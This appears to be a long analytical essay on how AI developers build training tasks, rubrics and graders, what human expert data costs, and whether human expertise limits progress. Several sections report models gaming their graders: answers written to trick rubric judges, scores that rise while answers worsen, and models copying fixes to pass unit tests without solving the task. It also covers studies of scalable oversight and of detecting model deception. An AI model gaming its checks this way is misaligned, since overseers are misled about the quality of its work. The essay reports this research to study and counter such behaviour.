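Yang, Zhang and colleagues repair rubrics before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, another confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. Training with them also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method needs no expert time, but it can only repair faults that one of the models detects, so a wrong dose, for example, would stay in the rubric if every model accepted it as correct.

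Training can also produce habits that nobody foresaw. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest revising rubrics during training, but they didn't try it. If experts spent half an hour per task reading the latest answers and revising the rubric, each round of revision for 10,000 tasks would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000 at $100 an hour.

Yang, Guo and colleagues vary the rubric without expert hours or extra gradings. At each step they ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. Ignoring about half of the criteria raised the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-weight model late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The model's best score during training rose by only 0.3 and 2.3 points, so the method mainly slows the later decline. It also can't supply a criterion that was missing from the start.

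### Checking some criteria with a program

The robust rubric rewards method of May 2026 addresses both kinds of failure. A program checks whatever it can, and an answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward. Yu and colleagues tested the grading on 1,000 deliberately defective answers, some that reached no conclusion and others written to trick the grader. Adding the program reduced the share of criteria that the grader wrongly credited from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent for answers with no conclusion, and from 21.2 to 18.0 per cent for the tricks.

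The improvement is modest because a language model still has to find the value that the program checks. For the tricks, the error rate was higher on criteria that went through the program (21.4 per cent) than on those that a judge model decided (13.7 per cent). Frontier models wrote these rubrics, so the method took no expert hours. But a program can't check a criterion that is missing from the rubric, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric quality can become the bottleneck.

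### Stopping early

Stopping early limits the damage if the developer can tell when to stop. Developers can't rely on the training score for this, because with a weak judge it keeps rising after the answers start to get worse. They can have a stronger judge grade a sample from time to time, or use a signal that Mahmoud and colleagues devised, which needs no judge. The researchers gave the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each test prompt, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As training works, the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

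How much early stopping helps varies widely. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weak judge, picking the version with the highest training score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of the panel's score, while picking by the new signal lost at most 0.13. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' science run, Claude's score fell by 21.5 points after its peak, so stopping at the peak would have avoided a much larger loss. Early stopping could also have avoided the late decline in the Autorubric run.

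Stopping training early helps much less with rubric gaps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a repeat of the medical training lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 55.8 to 35.9 per cent within the first 50 of 300 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues' signal can't detect this damage, because it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, including its omissions. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the signal kept improving to the end, although the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. An expert could notice the problem by reading the answers. Checking 300 answers at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours and costs $7,500 at $100 an hour, much less than revising every rubric.

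### Unit tests can be gamed too

Unit tests and exact answers also have flaws, so it would be unfair to compare rubrics with a perfect test. A model that copies a fix from a later version of a program passes every unit test without solving the problem, and a missing test leaves a gap just as a missing rubric criterion does. Training on exact answers can also go wrong late in a run. Yu and colleagues found that overfitting, where a model does better in training but worse on new questions, was more pronounced when they rewarded only the final answer than when they used their rubrics.

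Unit tests still avoid some of the errors that judge models make, because running the code gives the same result however persuasively the model describes it. An engineer who finds a loophole in a test can also close it and confirm that the old trick now fails, whereas a judge model may accept the same trick in different wording. None of these studies measured how often newly passed unit tests are undeserved, so there is no figure for code to compare with the 15 to 21 per cent of new medical credits that the panel rejected under the stronger judge. A program is the safer grader for work it can test, but no program can test a reply about a baby's fever, so developers have to choose between rubrics, preference models with biases of their own, and imitation.

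## How much of the work models can do themselves

The expert work behind a task has six parts: choosing the task and writing the request, writing a solution, listing the criteria, weighting them, grading the model's attempts, and checking that the task and its grader are sound. A lawyer could do all six for the flour contract. Models now do most of the grading in rubric-based training. They also draft many solutions and criteria, and help produce thousands of software tasks. How well they do each part depends largely on whether something outside the model, such as a test or an expert's answer, can show when they are wrong.

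### Mining tasks from existing code

Open-source projects keep a public record of every change to their code. A typical change starts with a user's report of a bug. The programmer who fixes it often adds a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The report can then serve as the request, the test as the grader and the fix as the reference solution.

*SWE-rebench* (2025), from the cloud company Nebius, automates the collection of such tasks. The team started with about 450,000 changes to Python programs and looked for those that resolved a reported problem and came with tests. A language model read each project's files and worked out how to install the program. The team's software then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept the change only if a failing test now passed. This left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 changes.

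*SWE-smith* (2025) plants new bugs in working programs, so it doesn't need a record of old ones. A language model rewrites part of a program to include a mistake, or a simple script removes a condition or swaps an operator. If tests that used to pass now fail, the damaged program becomes a task, and a model can write the bug report. The team made about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for roughly $1,360, or less than three cents each. At $200 each, the lowest price that Barber and Denain heard for a finished task, 50,000 tasks would have cost $10 million.

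Both methods draw on existing software and tests. Programmers spent years deciding what each program should do and writing tests for it, and the three cents cover none of that work. The methods also produce only the kinds of task found in this material, which has many examples of repairing a function but few of deciding whether a program needs the function at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that models now build most training environments, but a model that builds an environment still needs a criterion for success in it.

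### Choosing tasks in other fields

Law firms and hospitals also keep records of finished work, but few of these come with a grader. A closed case file shows what the lawyers did but not which other approaches would have been acceptable. Much of this material is also confidential. Foody writes that the clearest picture of economically valuable work is inside companies, and Mercor now builds a separate benchmark for each of its business customers. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) quotes Foody's co-chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, as saying that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on a particular firm's systems, policies and unusual cases. Both men sell this service, but a model can't apply a company's unwritten rule about late deliveries unless somebody tells it the rule.

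Models can turn existing human work into new tasks. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) needed research proposals on AI safety for experts to compare. They gave 93 human-written proposals to Claude Opus 4.6 and had it work out what question might have led to each one. They then removed questions that were vague or gave away the proposal's main idea, and added some of their own. The model generated 135 new proposals from the resulting 45 questions.

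### Writing solutions

In software, a model can write the demonstrations too, because tests can filter out its failed attempts. SWE-smith had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt its tasks and trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 5,000 successful attempts. That model solved 40 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing.

When a task has no tests, someone has to tell a correct solution from one that only looks correct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One employer's tasks can't represent all professional work. A draft that falls short may also still save time if an expert can correct it faster than write a new one. But every attempt is graded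 against the reference answer, so that answer has to be right, and an expert at least has to read the draft closely.

### Writing and weighting criteria

The fairest comparison of model-written and expert-written criteria uses both on the same prompts, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their HealthBench training experiment. They found a gap of 2.8 points between model-written and physicians' rubrics, which closed when the model had a reference answer to work from. This suggests that an expert who has already written a good answer may not need to write the criteria as well.

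In a second experiment, they tested the criteria without training a model on them. For each of about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, they took a physician-approved answer and made a worse copy through controlled edits. Judge models of different sizes then scored both versions. The judges picked out the approved answer most reliably with rubrics based on a reference answer, less reliably with rubrics written without one, and least reliably with no rubric. Small judge models gained the most. However, the edits may have been easier to catch than the mistakes a model makes in practice. Farrow and colleagues also found that even physicians' rubrics often miss a planted error.

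*RubricBench* (2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, selected so that the worse one often looks better, with criteria written by experts for each request. Judges that used the experts' criteria chose the better answer considerably more often than judges that used criteria written by models. The experts worked from the instructions alone, without seeing a reference answer. Their advantage seems to come from recognising which requirements matter when an answer is polished but wrong.

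Models seem especially likely to leave errors out of the rubrics they write. In the automatically written medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, less than 9 per cent of the weight was for errors or things to avoid, whereas about 30 per cent of the physicians' criteria that Agnoli and colleagues examined in HealthBench described errors. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts weight and the other counts criteria, and the prompts differ. A reference answer doesn't help much, because it shows only what a good reply contains. A doctor who has seen patients take a relative's heart tablets will think to include a criterion about that, but a model can't derive it from an ideal reply that never mentions tablets.

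A light edit by an expert can make a large difference on a single prompt, as when Hisada and colleagues' physicians adapted the chest-pain rubric to Japan. But their study measured grading, not training, so it doesn't show how much a model would improve if it were trained with rubrics that experts had edited.

Weighting the criteria may be the easiest part of a rubric to hand over to a model. Gunjal and colleagues had the model that wrote each criterion also give it a number and a label such as "essential", and removing the labels didn't lower the trained model's score. However, the judge in that experiment gave each answer one overall mark and could still weight the criteria itself. When a program adds up fixed weights, a wrong weight can rank dangerous advice above safe advice. An expert with little time could leave most weights to the model and mark only the errors that should disqualify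 an answer.

### Grading and checking

Grading now takes the fewest expert hours, because cheap judge models do most of it. People still have to check samples, since training can push a model towards answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

Models can do some of the checking too. If a model solves a task and an independent test confirms the solution, nobody needs to pay a person to solve it blind to show that it can be solved. That leaves people with the tasks that models fail on every attempt, which also tend to take the longest to solve. Models can also search for loopholes in rubrics, as in *RubricArmor*, but they can't repair a mistake that they all judge to be correct.

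### Feedback under written principles

Developers save the most human work when they write down only general principles and let the model produce the feedback. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Chen and colleagues describe it as an early effort to turn unspoken ideas of quality into explicit criteria.

In the first of the method's two stages, the model answers a request meant to elicit harmful content. It then receives one of 16 written principles, criticises its answer against that principle and rewrites it. After several rounds, the developers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers train a preference model on these choices, as InstructGPT's developers did with human choices, and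 use its scores for reinforcement learning.

The method produced 182,831 comparisons about harm without human raters. At two minutes each, they would have taken a person about 6,100 hours. But Bai and colleagues used about 135,000 human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful, and people had written over 42,000 of the harmful requests. The method replaced people where a short list of principles and the model's existing knowledge were enough to make a reasonable choice.

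Later methods go further. DeepSeek's model judges its own attempts under rubrics, and Chen and colleagues describe systems in which the criteria emerge from the model's behaviour during training and change as it improves. Such a system can make a model apply what it has already learned more consistently. But it has no obvious way to correct an error that the model repeats when it writes the answer, writes the criterion and grades the result. If the model treats 3,000 mg as the right dose of aspirin at every step, its self-criticism will not correct the dose.

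### Judging research before the results are in

Principles also help less when a good decision depends on experience that is hard to put into words. Baig and colleagues' benchmark tests this by measuring whether models can pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

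Before the discussion, the researchers also hardly agreed, choosing the same proposal as a colleague in 53 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. Afterwards, they agreed in 68 per cent of cases when they were highly confident in their judgements. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with that researcher's choice 77 per cent of the time.

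The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the weakest about 41 per cent. The models had the same scoring guide as the researchers, so they weren't simply missing the instructions. Baig and colleagues found two causes for the errors:

- Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.
- Models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the guide told them not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one.

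Examples of the researchers' choices helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning to judge the proposals.

Even the 60 per cent may overstate the models' ability, because it was the best score among the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested. If 19 people each tossed a coin to label 92 pairs, the best of them would match at least 55 of the labels, or 60 per cent, about half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48 per cent with little reasoning to 60 per cent with the most, which is one sign that it wasn't just lucky. However, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is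 best, but they suggest that ability in other kinds of work doesn't automatically carry over to this one.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had been tested at their best. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. This matters less than it seems for a developer who wants to replace experts, because without results the developer can't tell a model with better judgement from one with worse.

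Models do much better when the results can be measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems from AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate coding agent carried out the experiments for every model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing that the best human attempt needed to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its advantage in computing is 1.15 to 4.37 times, so it probably did better than the experts, but by an uncertain amount. AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception, that benchmarks can measure. Their best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

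In both experiments, the model got a bad score when it tried a bad idea and could then try another. In TASTE, the model had to recognise a bad idea without testing it. Experts who choose tasks face much the same problem, since nobody knows whether a set of legal tasks will improve a model until a developer has paid for the tasks and trained on them.

### What Mercor spends on models

Data vendors use models for much of the work surrounding the tasks, such as interviewing contractors. At Mercor, every candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which reads the candidate's résumé and asks follow-up questions, according to Contrary Research. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times. For Mercor's roughly 30,000 active contractors, one interview each adds up to about 10,000 hours of interviewing that recruiters didn't have to do.

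TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor says it spends three times as much on running models (inference) as on salaries. "Salaries" almost certainly doesn't include the contractors, so the ratio doesn't show that models do most of Mercor's work. In an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility*, Foody makes a similar comparison between tokens for the company's internal agents and "employee headcount". He also says that Mercor pays its experts over $3 million a day.

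That is about $1.1 billion a year. Three times as much would be $3.3 billion, more than Mercor's entire revenue, which Sacra estimates at a yearly rate of $3 billion. Foody also says the company is profitable, so the statement only makes sense if it refers to employees.

The same figures give a rough upper limit on the inference bill. According to 茄子, contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue. That is $2 billion at the October rate, which leaves $1 billion for salaries and inference. If inference costs three times as much as salaries and the company makes no loss, salaries can come to at most $250 million and inference to $750 million. Even then, Mercor would spend more than two and a half times as much on contractors as on models, although it has automated a good deal of what its own staff would otherwise do.

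### Which hours are left

In the earlier price example, an expert spent four hours writing a task, and a reviewer cost another $120, the equivalent of 1.2 hours at $100 an hour. Writing the request is about half the job, so suppose it takes two of those hours and the reference answer and the rubric take one each. Suppose also that an expert can correct a model's draft answer in 30 minutes and its draft rubric in 20. The developer grades 320 attempts, each of which would take an expert 15 minutes.

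| Part of the work | Expert alone | Expert with models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task and writing the request | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Reference answer | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Criteria and weights | 1 hour | 20 minutes |
| Review | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Grading 320 attempts | 80 hours | almost none |

Grading accounts for nearly all the hours saved, but hardly any developer would have paid for 80 hours of grading per task. Judge models mainly let developers train on work that would otherwise have been too expensive to grade.

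The savings on writing are smaller. If a model drafts only the rubric, the price of a task falls from $1,114 to about $971. If it also drafts the answer, the price falls to about $864. For ten thousand tasks, the hours of writing fall from 57,000 to about 40,000. Half of the original writing time went into choosing the task and writing the request, and having a model draft the answer and the rubric doesn't shorten that. A hard task may also need a blind solve, which adds four hours in this example.

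The savings also depend on experts reading the drafts carefully. If experts approve drafts without much thought and reviewers accept only 54 per cent of the tasks instead of 70, the price rises back to $1,114.

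## Where human expertise stops being enough

Having an expert correct a model's draft only makes sense while the expert can still improve it, which is no longer certain in some fields. People often describe this problem as running out of human data, a phrase that covers several shortages with different remedies. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three. A developer may lack quantity (more data of a kind it already has, such as coding tasks of the same difficulty), quality (examples of the same skill at a higher level) or coverage (data on skills missing from its collection, such as operating factory machines). Disagreement between experts is a separate problem, because buying more of their work may not settle what the model should learn.

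In post-training, developers can mostly fix a shortage of data by paying for more. In the earlier example, 500 experts working half-time write enough drafts for ten thousand tasks in under six weeks. Longer tasks cost more, but people who can write them are still available. Pretraining text is harder to replace because nobody can commission as much text as the internet contains, and Forethought thinks that limited data already somewhat reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs. It doesn't expect the quantity of data to hold back later progress much, because better AI software needs less data to reach the same ability and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

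### Work that nobody has recorded

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* roughly estimates how much work public AI benchmarks leave out. It uses O*NET, a US government catalogue that divides the workforce into 923 occupations with 18,797 tasks. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks that test models on realistic work and that the best models haven't yet mastered. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it. Only 924 tasks, or 4.9 per cent, qualify, and they belong to 208 of the 923 occupations.

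The benchmarks cover occupations very unevenly. Of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations, 29 have at least one covered task, compared with 12 of the 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners. The benchmarks cover many of a lawyer's tasks but hardly any of a legal secretary's or a court clerk's, although AI could affect all three jobs about equally. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

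Mercor sells the expertise that would fill these gaps, and it says the AI industry's bottleneck "isn't compute, it's human expertise". Its coverage figures are also lower because it left out benchmarks that models have mastered and limited the number per group of occupations. It acknowledges that an incomplete list understates coverage. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports much higher figures from another analysis, in which benchmarks together covered 56.5 per cent of work activities and 85.4 per cent of 41 skill categories. Part of the difference probably comes from the units, since a few prompts can more easily cover one broad skill category than hundreds of separate tasks.

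The map also counts public tests, not training data, so a developer may already have bought private tasks about court clerks' work. At the $1,114 per prompt calculated earlier, five prompts for each of the 17,873 uncovered tasks would cost about $100 million, and a hundred for each would cost about $2 billion. Leading developers could afford that, but many of the tasks are hard to turn into prompts. Lawyers' tasks in O*NET, for example, include supervising legal assistants and presenting evidence in court.

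Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most work, people have left plenty of descriptions and advice but no record of the steps they took. Code is an exception because the text is the work. Training a model on descriptions and advice about other work is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better learning methods wouldn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

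Forethought replies that people could make the missing records quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would record about 300 years of experience per job in four months. This assumes that AI will by then learn from about as little data as a person does. Companies may also refuse to hand over knowledge that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests exclusive deals, in which a model trained on a company's data works only for that company, but each model would then learn from only one company's experience instead of a whole industry's.

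### Can doctors still improve the answers?

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that when OpenAI built HealthBench, it had doctors write some answers on their own and edit others that a model had drafted. Editing improved the answers drafted by models from September 2024, and the doctors' unaided answers scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models, o3 and GPT-4.1, outscored the doctors' answers. The article gives no score for edited versions of these newer answers, however, and a model that outscores doctors working alone can still make mistakes that they would correct.

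Doctors also don't normally write long chat replies, so the format may favour the models. In a later test, HealthBench Professional, doctors still scored lower than the models despite having unlimited time and web access. They scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and a version set up for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built this test too, and Farrow and colleagues found its short rubrics hardly better than chance at telling a good answer from a damaged copy.

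Trials with other tests had similar results. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists three in which researchers compared doctors, doctors with AI and AI alone.

| Task and model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in six written cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Decisions about care in five written cases, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
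| Ten likeliest diagnoses in 302 published cases, a version of PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors with AI never did better than the AI alone. They scored higher than doctors without it, but in the first trial the difference was two points, which could be due to chance. The models are old, and the cases were tidier than real patients' records. A newer randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, also did not show that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

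In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers had nine primary care doctors write plans for 200 invented patients, read an AI recommendation and then revise their plans. The share of plans that followed published guidance rose from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent. On 3,200 similar cases, even the weakest of seven Gemini models reached 71.6 per cent without help, so the doctors probably made the AI's recommendations worse on average. But more than half of the 200 cases needed hospital or specialist care, and doctors tend to write short notes that leave things out. The researchers also graded the plans with another Gemini model, which they had calibrated only on AI-written plans.

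Editing still helps when the drafts are weak. In Kyoto, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, had eye doctors write discharge documents for six simulated patients. Specialists who didn't know how each document was produced rated the AI's unedited drafts lowest, and rated the drafts doctors had edited above documents written from scratch in most respects. The drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that was modest even for early 2025, when the trial took place.

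The same pattern may hold outside medicine. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 sessions in which people revised the abstracts of computer science papers. The editors improved weak passages but tended to make the strongest ones worse, and the abstracts were no better overall. This is weaker evidence than the medical trials, because the study scored the writing with automatic measures of style, and an unusually high score tends to fall after almost any change.

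### When experts disagree

Hiring more experts helps if their mistakes are independent. If each grader is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 per cent. In practice, people often make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by AI. Individual workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and the majority of about five 80.6 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 90 per cent of the time.

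Experts can also disagree because several answers are good, which may account for some of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares how clinicians reply to patients' messages. A draft written by another clinician saved only 24 per cent of the editing, and one from the best general model saved about 26 per cent. The model's drafts were about as useful as a colleague's, so more replies from other clinicians would probably not improve them much.

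A developer could train the model on one expert's preferences instead, but this works better for some experts than for others. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tested how well models could match the scores of nine experts. The results varied widely, and adding an expert's explanations didn't reliably help. When experts disagree about what makes an answer good, the developer has to decide whose judgement to follow.

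### The argument for a human ceiling

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and their work. The argument that progress will slow at this ceiling assumes that current methods extract skill that people already have. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and the start-up Mechanize turns existing software into tasks. The assumption clearly holds for demonstrations, but only partly for reinforcement learning, because a model can find a solution that the task's author wouldn't have thought of.

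The next premise is that models are surpassing the people who teach them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that they have done so on many well-defined tasks with checkable results, while people remain better at working reliably over long periods and at producing original work. Human experts may therefore have nothing left to teach a model about diagnosing written cases long before that is true of looking after a patient for ten years.

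The last premise is that beyond this level, somebody has to make better examples from scratch. Filtering existing data can't produce them, and developers can't hire a better expert if none exists. But a model can improve its answer by spending much longer than usual on a problem, and the developer can then train it to produce the improved answer directly. Repeating this could raise the quality further, but it takes computing power that copying an expert's answer doesn't.

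A common reply is that judging work is often easier than doing it. An engineer can measure whether a program runs twice as fast without knowing how to write it. Forethought notes that human experts already build tasks that models use to produce data above the level of human experts. When a program can check the result, the skill of the person who wrote the task doesn't limit how good a solution can be. The reply is weaker for work like the research proposals in TASTE, because experienced researchers hardly agreed about them before discussing them.

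Forethought argues that passing the ceiling will slow progress but not stop it. It is describing a period when AI systems improve AI software largely by themselves, so that each advance takes less time than the one before. Suppose three advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months, and making better data from scratch adds 50 per cent to each. They then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, or 31.5 months in total instead of 21, but each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. It also points out that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect must be small.

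This conclusion depends on the delay lengthening each advance by the same proportion. That is plausible for AI research, where experiments measure many of the results. But where people have to judge the work, each generation's output may be harder to judge than the last, so the proportion may grow. If the three advances took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they otherwise would, each would take 18 months and progress would no longer accelerate.

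### When bad work looks good

If graders can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the others. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers contain an error, and graders notice only half of these errors. Training might reduce the visible errors from 10 to 1 and leave the 10 hidden ones. The graders would then report an error rate of 1 per cent when the true rate was 11 per cent. Training could even increase the hidden errors if the answers that contain them seem more complete or confident.

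References can make an AI's error harder to notice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer questions and then showed them an AI's answers with sources. The doctors could then revise their own answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They also rated whether the sources supported the AI's answer. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These groups are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible.

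### Giving graders an AI critic

Developers can give human graders a model that points out flaws or suggests a verdict. OpenAI built one called CriticGPT. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone, according to Jain and colleagues.

Jain and colleagues' own fact-checking study had more success. The AI alone judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, more than the majority of human raters. However, on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3 per cent. When people were also shown the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on them too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more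 leading kinds of help began to do harm.

Later studies with a wider range of tasks found smaller benefits. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

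*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger study, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. Without help, the majority of three raters was right on 62.5 per cent of the questions, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. Raters were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they could see up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6 per cent, while their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent. When Gemini instead split each question into parts and filled in many of the answers, overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but raters' accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

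A developer who checks only whether assistance makes graders more accurate can therefore miss a serious loss. If someone could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters, the combination would be right on 78.0 per cent of the questions. With raters who had seen Sonnet's suggestions, the figure would be about 72 per cent, because they repeated more of its errors. This favours collecting people's judgements before they see the model's, but the developer still has to decide which to believe when they differ. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of using confidence to decide, and on average these scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

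The raters in these three studies were mostly online workers, not specialists in the subject. Expertise may help, but the dermatology results suggest that experts can still accept a well-supported error.

Another approach gives each expert a smaller part of the judgement. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that no single expert can solve. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a rare disease may still be able to rule out a heart condition. Suppose that each question has four possible answers and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model then has a one-in-three chance of being the one that the expert rules out, so

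accuracy = 1 − 3 × share of the model's answers that experts rule out.

If experts rule out 10 per cent of the model's answers, its accuracy is about 70 per cent, although nobody has identified the right answer to any question. The method needs a list of possible answers, so it wouldn't work directly for a legal memo.

### Mathematics, medicine and running a company

Running out of better human examples matters little for formal proofs in mathematics, because a proof checker can verify every logical step, even in a proof that no mathematician could have found. The precursor of DeepSeek-R1 improved greatly at competition problems without human examples of reasoning. Mathematicians still have to decide which questions are worth answering and check that a formal statement means what they intended.

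Medical advice has no such checker, and patient outcomes are a slow and noisy test. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a trial in ordinary clinics in which AI improved the quality of treatment plans but didn't significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. The trial may have missed a small benefit, or the plans may have improved in ways that made little difference to patients. Medical knowledge also changes. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the reference work BMJ Best Practice made substantive clinical changes to 140 of its US topics. On cases about these changes, Gemini models followed the new guidance 70.9 per cent of the time on average, and giving them the updated text added 15 points. Even a model that outscores doctors on written cases needs new results from clinical research, which more rubrics from doctors can't replace.

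Training data covers little of the work of running a company, and experts can't grade that work reliably. An experienced manager can write a rubric for a plan to enter a new market, but whether the plan is good depends on how customers and competitors react. Reed argues that this information doesn't exist until somebody tries the plan, so no simulation can supply it. Forethought expects AI to learn such work quickly anyway, because a learning method developed on digital tasks can transfer to new kinds of work, as the human ability to learn did. Reed doubts that developers could tell which learning method is best without testing on real problems. Even if Forethought is right about the method, a company that enters a market sees the result of only one plan, perhaps years later, and never learns how the alternatives would have done.

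## Does human data or compute limit progress?

People who argue about whether human data or compute (the chips and electricity used for training and experiments) limits AI progress often mix up three questions: which costs more, which would slow progress more if developers could get no more of it, and which is harder to expand. The answers can differ, because a developer could spend far more on one than the other and still need both, and the amount spent on either doesn't show how quickly its supply could grow.

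### What developers spend

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They calculated the data cost by adding up the estimated revenues of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and the compute cost by adding up the cost of the final training runs of six models released that year, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

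These totals don't cover the same work. The vendors' revenue comes from all their customers, not just those that trained the six models, and it pays for data used in experiments and unreleased models. The compute total covers only the final training runs, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Their data total also has gaps, such as developers' own data teams, but research compute is a very large omission.

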